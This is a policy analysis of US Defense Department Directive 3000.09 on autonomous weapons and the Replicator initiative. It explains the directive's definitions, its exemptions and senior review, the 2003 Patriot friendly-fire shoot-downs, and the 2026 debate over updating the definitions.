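# US Directive 3000.09 and the Replicator Initiative: Autonomous Weapons Permitted Through Review

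## The directive, the Replicator program and the idea of permission through review

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the main US policy on autonomous weapons. Once activated, these weapons can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The department issued the directive on 21 November 2012 and reissued it on 25 January 2023. It does not ban any type of autonomous weapon. Some types need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military puts them into use, while others go through ordinary procurement. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that US policy does not prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons, "contrary to a number of news reports".

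### An internal rule

A directive is an internal order of the department. Under the Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), the rulebook for such documents, a directive sets policy, assigns responsibilities and delegates authority, and one on a subject like this needs the signature of the Secretary or the Deputy Secretary. (The department has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.) Ashton Carter signed the 2012 version as Deputy Secretary, and Kathleen Hicks approved the 2023 text in the same post. The 2023 text binds the armed services, the Joint Staff, the regional and functional commands and the defense agencies, but not agencies outside the department.

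The directive is department policy rather than a law passed by Congress, so it can be changed without Congress's consent. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Secretary to notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service. A later Deputy Secretary could loosen, tighten or cancel the review, and a president can order the department to do any of these. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that gave the department 90 days to review and update the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

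The rulebook limits a directive of this kind to 12 pages and does not allow it to contain procedures. The 2023 directive is 24 pages long and contains the whole review procedure. Unless the department makes an exception, a reissue in the current format would have to move much of that procedure into a lower-ranking document, which an under secretary can approve.

### Why the department wrote the directive, and why it reissued it

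Carter (2022) later gave a personal account of the directive's origin in *The Moral Dimension of AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, an essay in the journal *Daedalus*. He described imagining a press conference on the morning after an airstrike had killed bystanders, and telling the cameras that "the machine did it". He thought the public would rightly reject that answer as immoral. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) states its purpose in drier terms, as minimizing the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", which are attacks on people or objects that commanders did not mean to hit. The two accounts fit together reasonably well, because an officer can hardly answer for a weapon that behaves in ways nobody expected.

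The ethicist Wendell Wallach (2013), in *Terminating the Terminator*, read the directive less charitably, as an effort to quell public concern and block attempts at restriction. Two days before it came out, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic had published a report on what campaigners call killer robots that called for an international ban. The timing is weak evidence for Wallach's reading. Department-wide policies take months to coordinate (the current rulebook allots 160 working days to a new one, after drafting), so the report cannot have prompted the text, though it may have affected the release date. Wallach conceded that timing might be the only connection between the two. But the directive gave US diplomats something to offer in place of a ban. In *NOTEWORTHY*, Paul Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, calls its key phrase, "appropriate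 levels of human judgment", a centerpiece of the US position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

The 2012 directive was the first policy announcement by any country on fully autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), and people misread it almost at once. Lauren Kahn's *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (2023) reports that Human Rights Watch described it as the world's first moratorium on such weapons. The directive did not pause development, and its expiry date of November 2022 was a standard clause about how long the document would stay in force. Some leaders inside the department also misread it, taking the extra review for a bureaucratic barrier and treating autonomous weapons as forbidden in practice. Other campaigners did not think the directive stopped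 such weapons, and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) subtitled its *US killer robot policy* "Full speed ahead".

By 2022 the directive was due for renewal under the department's ten-year rule. ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, a reprint of the department's news release, lists three reasons for the update: advances in technology, changes in the department's structure and changes in the security environment. The structure had changed in 2018, when the department split in two the office of the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, one of the officials whose signature the 2012 text required. The department had also adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, and nobody had settled how those related to the directive. On security, Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, points in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*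 (2025) to the war in Ukraine, where jamming can cut the link between a drone and its remote pilot but does not stop a weapon that needs no link. Horowitz adds that confusion about the old text, inside and outside the Pentagon, was enough by itself to justify a new one.

An unnamed official in the news release called the update "a clarification, not a major change". Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the policy an inadequate response to the dangers of these weapons, agreed that the revision did not radically change it. Since the department and one of its sharpest critics agree, the core of the policy probably did not change much. Scharre's line-by-line comparison shows smaller changes, some of which loosen the policy and some of which tighten it. Testing and training once had to "ensure" that a weapon worked as expected, but now they need only "provide sufficient confidence" that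 it will. The list of weapons that can skip the senior review also grew. However, the 2023 text adds a limit on where an engagement can take place to the 2012 limit on how long it can last, and weapons that change substantially after approval now need a fresh review.

### The "human in the loop" that the policy does not require

A common belief holds that US policy requires a "human in the loop" before a weapon can use lethal force. The phrase belongs to a set of three:

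- With a human *in* the loop, a person selects the target, or a specific group of targets, and the weapon attacks only what that person selected.
- With a human *on* the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- With a human *out of* the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets after activation with no further action by a person.

The directive permits all three arrangements, subject to its conditions, but uses none of the three phrases. Even senior officers have got this wrong. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 analysis by Gregory Allen for the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes two of them. The four-star general in charge of Army Futures Command described the requirement for a human decision as "well within our current policies". A colonel working on defenses against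 small drones said in 2021 that the military had no authority to take the human out of the loop. Allen points out that the policy allowed autonomy for that sort of defense and expressly exempted it from the senior review.

Carter's own record shows how easily the confusion arises. As Secretary of Defense from 2015 to 2017, Carter told people who asked about autonomous lethal weapons that the department would not use "truly autonomous systems" to apply lethal force. Yet the directive Carter had signed included a procedure for approving such weapons. The same essay calls requiring a "man in the loop" "technically ignorant and utterly infeasible", since these machines are meant to work faster than people and often without contact with them. Perhaps by "truly autonomous" Carter meant weapons for which no person is responsible. But the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects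 and attacks targets without further operator action, and under that definition the public answer misstated the policy.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. In practice, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a person must assess the environment and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. Human judgment can therefore come entirely before the weapon finds its target.

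Horowitz illustrates this with the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that the Navy has used since 1980 to shoot down missiles and aircraft approaching a ship. An operator normally controls it directly. When more threats arrive than a person can track, the operator switches it to an automatic mode and it engages them by itself. A commander has decided to defend the ship with the gun, and the operator has decided when to use automatic fire, but no one picks the individual targets. Horowitz then imagines a future air-to-air missile fired where communications are jammed. After the pilot launches it, the missile uses image-recognition software to search for an enemy aircraft, attacks what it identifies, and cannot be recalled. In Horowitz's view, the pilot exercises the human judgment the directive requires by launching the missile, much as a pilot does when launching an existing radar-guided missile.

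The directive deliberately omits the loop phrase. Horowitz argues that the phrase suggests continuous supervision, which even ordinary guided weapons do not get after launch, and that belief in a loop requirement has held back useful weapons. He is an official defending his own office's work, but the directive's text supports the factual part of his argument. He leaves open how much judgment is enough. A 2018 US government paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, calls "appropriate" a flexible term, with no fixed level of human judgment for every context. That flexibility lets one standard cover a ship's gun and a drone that hunts radars, but it also leaves outsiders no fixed minimum against which to judge a particular weapon.

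Nuclear weapons are the exception. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a separate policy document, commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. So the government wrote the phrase into policy where it wanted that commitment.

### Replicator

The directive governs how the department may approve autonomous weapons, while Replicator was an attempt to buy autonomous systems quickly and in bulk. Hicks announced the program on 28 August 2023, seven months after approving the directive's new text, with the aim of fielding thousands of uncrewed systems by August 2025. A former defense official put the number fielded by the deadline in the hundreds. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) describes the first batch as "attritable", which means cheap enough that commanders can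 accept losing them. Hicks presented the program as an answer to China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops, and officials drew on Ukraine's use of low-cost drones against a bigger army. Replicator used the word "autonomous" more loosely than the directive does. The program could include sensor networks and supply vehicles, and the directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so a large purchase of autonomous systems need not mean a large number of senior reviews.

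### Review, prohibition and tool-only commitments

Permission through review is a rule that allows a technology once named officials have checked it against listed conditions, whereas a prohibition rules the technology out whatever the checks would show. For example, a regulator licenses a new drug for certain uses if the company's trial results provide good enough evidence of safety and benefit. A drug that is refused can be approved later under the same rule if the evidence improves. Heroin, however, is banned in the United States, and a seller with excellent purity tests still could not get it onto pharmacy shelves unless the rule changed.

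Carter makes the same comparison, likening qualified review of AI to the safety and efficacy testing of a vaccine before its release. The comparison fits the directive in that a review can reject a weapon. The flow chart in the 2023 text ends either in permission to proceed or in the instruction "Do not develop or field the system." The comparison fits less well in that a drug regulator judges somebody else's product, whereas the department judges weapons that it wants for itself. How well review protects people also depends on how thorough it is. Carter cites the Boeing 737 Max, two of which crashed after the aviation regulator reportedly failed to check changes to the flight controls thoroughly.

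A condition for approval works as a ban on a weapon if no version of that weapon could meet it. Scharre concludes that under the 2023 text the department cannot field an autonomous weapon with no limits on time and place, and a weapon that nobody could use lawfully would fail its legal review. But these conditions limit how a weapon behaves, so an autonomous weapon that stays within them can still be approved, including one that attacks people.

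A tool-only commitment is a law, a treaty or a company's pledge to build AI that assists human decisions rather than AI that pursues goals on its own. It works like a prohibition because it rules out a kind of system no matter how well that system performs in tests. A missile that hits the tank an operator selected looks like a tool. A drone that searches a valley and attacks any tank it finds is harder to classify. If a tool must leave the choice of target to a person, the drone is not a tool. It would count as one if an accountable commander only had to choose the mission, but that definition would also include many other systems that act alone for hours after a person starts them.

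The US Defense Department's choice to allow autonomous weapons through review, rather than forbid them, may affect tool-only commitments outside the department. Horowitz hopes other countries will use the directive as a model for their own policies, and the department buys from companies that may have made their own promises about what their AI will not do. If the US government asked other states or AI developers to build only tools, it would be asking them to accept a restriction that it has declined to place on its own weapons.

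## How the directive decides which weapons need approval

Under the 2023 text, a weapon needs senior officials' review and approval only if the directive applies to it, it is an autonomous weapon, and it doesn't belong to an exempt class. A military service that wants a new weapon, or wants to modify an old one, must determine whether the weapon meets these conditions before formal development and again before fielding.

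None of the directive's rules apply to an excluded system. An exempt weapon does not need the senior review, but its developers still have to test it under realistic conditions, train its operators and design it so that people can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment.

### What the directive leaves out

Paragraph 1.1.b of the Department of Defense's 2023 text lists seven exclusions:

- autonomous or semi-autonomous cyber capabilities
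- unarmed platforms, such as a surveillance drone that carries no weapons
- unguided munitions, such as ordinary artillery shells
- munitions that an operator guides manually, for example by wire or laser
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems.

The last of these is new, and the other six go back to 2012. Some are easy to explain, since an unguided shell cannot select a target and a person steers a wire-guided missile. Mines are harder to explain, because an anti-vehicle mine explodes when its sensor detects a vehicle that nobody specifically chose, which sounds a lot like an autonomous weapon. The directive gives no reason for leaving mines out, but it is probably because they already have their own treaty rules and policies.

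In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), Horowitz said that the department saw no need to add a cyber requirement to the directive because several other policies already govern cyber systems. So a program that finds and disables enemy networks by itself does not go through this review.

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, but once a service arms a surveillance drone, the directive applies to it. If the armed version can choose its own targets, it needs senior review unless an exemption covers it. Critics had complained that the first armed drones escaped proper review because the military originally deployed them unarmed for surveillance, and Human Rights Watch suggests that the 2023 rules on modified systems may be a response. The directive binds only the Defense Department, so it does not apply to the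 CIA, which has also used armed drones.

The directive covers non-lethal force and non-kinetic force (force that works without a projectile or an explosion), so a jammer that blinds an enemy radar counts as a weapon.

### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

The directive defines autonomous weapons as those that can select and engage targets by themselves once activated. This includes operator-supervised weapons, which are designed so that an operator can stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, even when the weapon malfunctions. Having a supervisor is therefore not enough to avoid the review, although many accounts treat supervised weapons as a middle category between autonomous and semi-autonomous.

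A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. As long as the operator decides which targets to attack, the software can find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, decide when to fire and steer the weapon into the target.

The definition also covers "fire and forget" missiles, including some that find their target only after launch. Such a missile may not be able to tell the tank the operator chose from another tank beside it. It still counts as semi-autonomous if the crew follows procedures that maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The classification therefore depends partly on how the crew launches the missile.

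The Congressional Research Service points out that these definitions rest mainly on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. An old and fairly simple weapon can therefore be autonomous. In Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), Noah Tan considers the Israeli Harpy drone arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. Since the early 1990s, the Harpy has been able to destroy enemy radars by homing in on their signals, and nobody has to choose the particular radar it hits.

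Whether a weapon needs approval then depends on what counts as selecting a target. The Department of Defense's 2012 text defined target selection as the "determination" to attack one target or a specific group of them, but it did not define a specific group. The physicist Mark Gubrud (2015) argued that this left a large gap. A semi-autonomous weapon could have every technical ability of an autonomous one except target selection, and the operator could select the targets before the weapon began searching. In Gubrud's view, the military could send such a weapon to hunt for targets and still call it semi-autonomous.

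The 2023 text closes much of that gap by defining a specific target group as a "discrete group of potential targets", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of enemy tanks or flotilla of enemy vessels. The definition excludes a general class of targets, or a specific type such as one model of tank, which rules out the reading that worried Gubrud. Scharre calls this the most significant clarification in the new text, because it bears directly on what an autonomous weapon is. The 2023 text also changed the definition of target selection from a "determination" to an "identification" of targets for engagement. That change may not have helped, since the directive also lets semi-autonomous weapons identify *potential* targets. A potential target becomes a target for engagement when someone decides to attack it, and the older wording made that clearer.

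### One drone, three missions

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area, then dives on a target and explodes. Suppose the Army wants one for destroying tanks. The same aircraft could fly any of these missions:

- *A picked tank.* The operator sees a tank on the drone's video feed and marks it. The drone follows that tank and hits it.
- *A named formation.* A reconnaissance aircraft is watching eight tanks on a particular road. The operator selects that column and sends four drones, whose software works out which tanks to hit.
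- *A search.* The operator draws a box on the map, ten kilometers on each side, and orders the drone to attack any T-72 tank it finds there in the next hour.

A drone built only to attack a tank that a person has picked is semi-autonomous and doesn't need senior review. The same is true of a drone built to attack a formation that a person has named, because the person has selected a discrete group and the software is allowed to rank targets within it. A drone that searches for any T-72 is an autonomous weapon, because a person has chosen the model of tank, the place and the time, but not the specific tanks. None of the exemptions covers such a drone, so the Army would need senior approval.

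The box and the time limit do not make the drone semi-autonomous, although the directive requires limits of that kind and reviewers check for them. If an operator watched the search and could call off the strike, the drone would be operator-supervised, but it would still need approval because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defense.

A mission can also change from an attack on a formation into a search while the drones are in the air. Tan describes a brigade that launches a swarm at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. According to Just Security, it is uncertain whether the drones may then hunt them down one by one. A sensible reading would depend on whether some sensor has tracked those tanks the whole way. If so, they are still the targets the operator selected. If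 the drones merely attack whatever tanks they find nearby, some of those tanks may never have belonged to the formation, and the mission has become a search. But the directive sets no such test, and a drone that cannot tell the two situations apart could move from one class into the other without anybody deciding that it should.

A software update can do the same thing deliberately. Suppose the Army bought the drone to hit tanks that someone has marked, and has used it for five years. The manufacturer then offers an update that lets it recognize T-72s and strike them without anyone marking a target. The airframe and warhead are unchanged, but the updated drone is an autonomous weapon, and the 2023 text requires senior review when a non-autonomous weapon is modified to become autonomous. Kahn notes that this applies even if the original system has been in use for years. The Army would need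 approval before formal development of the update and again before fielding it. It would need both approvals even if the drone kept its old mark-and-strike mode, because the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers only those with no mode meant to work autonomously. An update that only helped the drone track a marked tank in smoke would not trigger the review.

Even after the officials approved the searching drone, it could need their approval again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures came to "substantially differ" from those they had approved. The directive does not define "substantially", but adding trucks to the target list might qualify, as might moving the drone from open desert into a city.

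A weapon's class can also change without any new code. The Altius drones made by the US company Anduril can recognize and track targets and, according to Tan, carry out a whole mission by themselves. But the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must make the final decision on whether to attack. Tan concludes that the design and the operating procedures turn what could be an autonomous weapon into a semi-autonomous one. The directive's wording allows this because it defines autonomous weapons by what they *can* do and semi-autonomous weapons by what they are *intended* to do. One drone could meet both definitions, in which case the exemption depends on its intended use.

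That makes the stated intention very important, and intentions can change quickly in a war. The directive requires combatant commanders, the senior officers who run US operations in a region or a specialty, to ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions without specific approval. So an order to let the drones attack without the operator's final call would need senior approval, just as the software update would. But the commander who has to enforce this rule may also want the drones to keep working when the enemy jams them.

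The 2012 text required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they would not select and attack new targets by themselves if communications failed, as can happen under jamming. The 2023 text omits this requirement. In most cases the omission probably matters little, because a drone meant to select and attack targets on its own when its link fails has an autonomous mode and needs review anyway. But the 2012 requirement applied to the weapon's design, regardless of what the service said it intended.

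### The four exemptions

Paragraph 1.2.d lists the weapons that are exempt from senior review and go through ordinary procurement. The broadest exemption is for semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode, such as an anti-tank missile that a soldier locks onto one tank before firing. This exemption does not limit the type of target or the amount of force, so it covers weapons that kill people an operator has selected.

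Another exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles against "time-critical" or saturation attacks. A time-critical attack leaves no time to wait, and a saturation attack sends more weapons at once than the defenders could otherwise handle. The Phalanx gun on a Navy ship qualifies when its crew switches it to automatic fire against a salvo of missiles.

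The 2023 text added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels. It would cover, for example, a gun that shoots down drones attacking an uncrewed supply boat while an operator watches from another ship.

The remaining exemption covers autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The 2012 text gave "some forms of electronic attack" as an example, such as a jammer that finds an enemy radar and drowns out its signal. This is the only exemption that lets a weapon select and engage targets without operator supervision.

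| Type of weapon | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Exempt, with a design rule for lost communications on uncrewed platforms | Exempt if it has no autonomous mode; no separate rule for lost communications |
| Supervised, defending a base with people in it | Exempt, except for selecting people as targets | Exempt against materiel targets, even if the weapon is away from the base |
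| Supervised, defending a crewed ship, aircraft or vehicle | Exempt if the weapon is on board, except for selecting people as targets | Exempt against materiel targets, on board or linked by a network |
| Supervised, defending an uncrewed vehicle or vessel | Needs senior review | Exempt against materiel targets |
| Autonomous, non-lethal and non-kinetic | Exempt against materiel targets | Exempt against materiel targets |

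Every exemption except the one for semi-autonomous weapons is limited to targets that are "materiel," the military's word for equipment as opposed to people. According to Scharre, this means the same as the 2012 directive's phrase about not selecting humans as targets. A gun that automatically fires at missiles approaching a base can be exempt, but one that automatically fires at people approaching its fence would need senior review, even with a supervisor. Human Rights Watch accepts that an exception for anti-materiel defense may be legitimate, but it objects that the directive distinguishes people from objects mainly by loosening the rules for objects, when it could have banned autonomous weapons that target people.

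The materiel limit excludes weapons that target people as such. People can still be hurt, because aircraft and speedboats count as materiel, and a supervised gun might sink a speedboat with people aboard.

Two of the 2023 changes let people be farther from the weapon. Under the 2012 exemptions, a supervised weapon had to be on the crewed platform or at the crewed base it defended, so somebody nearby could physically shut it down if it malfunctioned. The 2023 provisions for networked defense and uncrewed vehicles don't have that condition. Scharre gives the example of Aegis, the Navy's ship-based air defense system. The department can now put a supervised system like Aegis on an uncrewed vessel without the approval from senior officials that the 2012 text would have required.

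Scharre also noticed that the exemption for uncrewed vehicles omits the words about local defense and time-critical or saturation attacks. The weapon must still be "defending" something, but the text does not specify how far away the target can be or how urgent the threat must be. The omission is odd because the case for acting without a human decision is weaker when a delay endangers only an uncrewed boat rather than sailors' lives. The operator also has to supervise remotely over a link that an enemy can jam, and the exemption does not specify what the weapon should do when the link goes down.

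### Who records that a weapon is exempt

Until 2023, the acquisition process did not require anyone to ask whether a weapon needed the review. Under the current directive, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must ensure that procurement guidance requires a written record whenever the department determines that a weapon is exempt. The record should be made before formal development and again before fielding, whatever the procurement route. Scharre describes this as creating a box to check, so that a weapon that needs review is not missed.

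The duty to record exemptions is useful but incomplete. The directive does not specify who makes the determination, and Human Rights Watch asked for clarity on this point. A service can ask the department's Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group whether a weapon needs review, but the group advises only on request. In practice, the organization that wants the weapon will often be the first to classify it, and it has an obvious interest in avoiding a longer review. The directive also does not require anyone to publish the records. Because the duty covers only exemptions, a service that wrongly excludes a system as not being a weapon system does not have to record that decision.

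### Do supervised defenses deserve lighter treatment?

The US Army's Patriot system, which uses radar-guided missiles to shoot down aircraft and missiles, is the best-documented test of the exemption for supervised defense. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorize the shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Under the directive, automatic mode makes Patriot an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and it fits the exemption when it guards a base against missiles.

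During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. According to FlightGlobal (2004), a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado on 22 March, killing both crew members, and another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the second shoot-down to a ballistic missile that did not exist. After the shoot-downs, Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's work on keeping Patriot crews alert.

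After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track on the radar. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. The officer meant only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were still in automatic mode. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile, found none and homed in on the F/A-18. An Army board later recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

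There are reasons to regulate this kind of weapon lightly. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an engagement. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The panel counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Requiring human permission can also weaken a defense. After the second shoot-down, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its authorization, even in self-defense. In Hawley's judgment, this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because there would often have been no time to ask. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction was never tested.

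But the system that killed three allied airmen in 2003 would have met the conditions for the exemption. It was defending against urgent attacks, it was meant to target missiles and not people, and its operators could intervene. The Defense Science Board blamed several failures. The equipment that identifies friendly aircraft by radio performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Batteries were often cut off from other sources of information about what was in the sky. The operating procedure was largely automatic, and crews were trained to trust the software. That procedure would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were nine enemy missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights, and the panel concluded that operators needed more control.

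Hawley also criticizes Patriot's automatic mode, which came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. The mode gave operators few points at which they could influence a decision. People are also bad at watching a machine for hours and then intervening correctly within seconds. Hawley argues that a poorly trained crew turns a supervised system into a fully automated one in practice, and is no longer sure what adequate training for this job would be. The directive's definition of a supervised weapon requires a design that gives operators the ability to intervene. Patriot had such a design, but the outcome depended on whether a tired crew could use that ability, which the definition does not address.

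It is less clear that a senior review would have saved the airmen. The reviewers check training and the design of the controls. Hawley had warned about both in a 1992 paper, but the Army's system and training developers did not act on it. A skeptical official from outside the Army might have taken the warning more seriously. However, Patriot entered service in 1984 with guidance not to use the automatic mode, and the Army came to rely on that mode only after the 1991 Gulf War. A review before fielding would have looked at a system that crews were supposed to operate by hand. Under the 2023 text, a similar change in how crews use a system would not trigger a review, because automatic defense against missiles is exempt.

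On this evidence the exemption is too broad. It depends on the kind of attack, what is under attack and the kind of target, but not on how many friendly or civilian objects the weapon might mistake for a target, which mattered most in Iraq. The directive exempts both a gun on a warship in open ocean and a missile battery in an area where many friendly aircraft are flying. Lighter treatment is easy to defend for the gun, because almost anything flying at the ship at high speed is a threat, but much harder to defend for the battery.

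### The 2026 dispute over the definitions

The presidential memorandum of June 2026, which ordered the department to update the directive, started a debate about what the directive's terms should cover. Tan wants the definitions updated rather than replaced. One practical reason is that military officers, companies and politicians already use the directive's vocabulary, though often loosely, and contractors tend to describe a product in whatever words will win the contract.

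Tan asks the department for two main improvements. The first is to show how its definitions apply to current weapons, particularly how tightly bounded a specific target group must be. A 2021 UN report on the war in Libya illustrates why this matters. It described government forces using a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, to attack retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone was fully autonomous, while its manufacturer maintains that a human operator carries out its precision strikes. Outsiders could not tell from the strikes alone who was right. The second improvement is to plan for AI agents that analyze incoming data and propose actions to commanders, which Scale AI calls "agentic warfare". According to Just Security, it is unclear where such systems would fall under the current categories.

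CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, observes that the directive defines an autonomous weapon by its function, yet people still apply the definition to the physical weapon. Bondar and Mande argue that in Ukraine the software connecting these weapons matters more. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone, and a program called Delta combines their video, shows commanders a shared picture of the battlefield and keeps the drones from getting in one another's way. The nearest US equivalent is the Maven Smart System, which was originally built for intelligence and targeting. Bondar and Mande expect such software to soon choose targets and decide when to strike without a human operator.

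The paper therefore proposes defining an autonomous weapon system as any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it sits inside a munition or runs as software that commands one. This definition keeps the directive's test but applies it to the agent. The paper also urges the United States to start experimenting with autonomy now and warns that Russia is already learning from use in combat, so the proposal is not a call for restraint.

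The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Both think the directive neglects the software around the weapon, and both would keep the idea that autonomy means selecting and engaging targets without an operator. But the CSIS proposal has a scope problem. Bondar and Mande write that the directive would then cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction. That is much wider than their own definition and could include a program that schedules fuel deliveries to a bomber squadron. They are also inconsistent about what counts as full autonomy. They state that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, then call Russia's V2U drone "fully autonomous" and describe Russia as already fielding such systems. If specialists can be this inconsistent in one short paper, Tan's request for worked examples looks like the more urgent fix.

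### AI that only recommends targets

Suppose a program studies satellite images, lists 50 vehicles it classes as enemy tanks and ranks them by importance. An officer picks one, and a crew attacks it. The 2023 text does not require senior review for this program. If the program is separate from any weapon, the department can treat it as something other than a weapon system, so the directive does not apply. If it is part of a weapon, it points out potential targets to an operator, which the directive expressly allows semi-autonomous weapons to do. The directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from the department's dictionary of military terms, so it does not itself settle which description is right. Even the formal CSIS definition would not cover the program, because a human still intervenes before the attack.

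The officer's choice may involve little judgment. Under the directive's definitions, an officer who approves every item on the list without looking at the images has still "selected" the targets, because the directive sets no minimum time or information for a selection. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, a 2026 interview with Horowitz, describes generals who trust their dashboards too much as a greater risk than killer drones. The Patriot crews also trusted their system too much, but everyone recognized that system as a weapon, unlike a dashboard.

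The position changes if the military removes the officer and sends the program's list straight to armed drones. The better reading of the 2023 text is that the program and the drones then form a single autonomous weapon, which needs senior approval before the military builds or uses it. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only targets that an operator has selected, and here no operator has selected any. A service that classified the program and the drones separately could still conclude that neither needs review, because the program fires nothing and each drone only flies to the coordinates it receives. The CSIS proposal would be most useful here, because it would turn the better reading into an explicit rule.

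## What the two senior approvals require

The Army would need approval from senior officials for the drone that searches a defined area for T-72 tanks, once before formal development and again before fielding.

### Who approves, and when

Under the Department of Defense's 2023 directive, the under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer, decide at both stages. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before formal development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who oversees buying and maintaining weapons, before fielding. All three must agree at each stage, so any one of them can stop the drone.

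Under the Department of Defense's 2012 version of the directive, the same three people made both decisions: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The acquisition office was split in 2018, so two under secretaries now each take part in one of the decisions. The current directive does not explain why the Vice Chairman replaced the Chairman.

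In a public interview transcribed in CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), Horowitz called the process "a huge bureaucratic lift." A year later, he described the same review as a simple checklist based on existing rules that puts no undue burden on a service. Both descriptions could be right. Most of the conditions already apply to any new weapon, but getting two under secretaries and a four-star officer to approve the same proposal takes a lot of staff work.

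Formal development of the largest programs begins at "Milestone B", the decision to move from maturing the technology to engineering a product. For smaller programs, it begins after the preliminary design review at the end of the technology phase. The directive's senior review does not cover earlier work. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the policy excludes science and technology, which according to Breaking Defense means lab work, early prototypes and field experiments. The Army could therefore build several searching drones and let them attack empty tanks on a test range before any of the three officials reviewed the idea. The reviewers would then have something concrete to examine, but the Army would already have spent money on the drone and would probably want to keep it.

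Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, as opposed to tests, exercises or experiments. The definition includes prototypes, so if the Army sent ten experimental drones to a unit in combat, it would be fielding them even without a production contract. The 2012 text defined neither fielding nor formal development, so people could dispute when a review was due.

It is less clear whether a finished drone that the Army buys from a company needs both reviews. Both are required for a weapon that is to be "developed and then fielded by DoD," which suggests that a finished product might need only the review before fielding.

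### Seven conditions at each stage

The officials must verify seven conditions before formal development and another seven before fielding. The 2012 text had five and six. Sorted by subject, the current lists look like this:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of judgment in the way the military plans to use the weapon | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its controls, doctrine and training allow it; crews have adequate training and controls they can readily understand |
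| Time and area | The design keeps engagements within the limits that commanders and operators intend | No separate condition |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for it | No separate condition |
| Failure and tampering | The design minimizes the probability and consequences of failures | Protections are in place, along with a system for monitoring changes that could cause failures |
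| Testing | Adequate test plans exist | Tests assess the weapon under realistic conditions and have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| AI principles | Plans exist for following the department's principles | The use of AI will be consistent with them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

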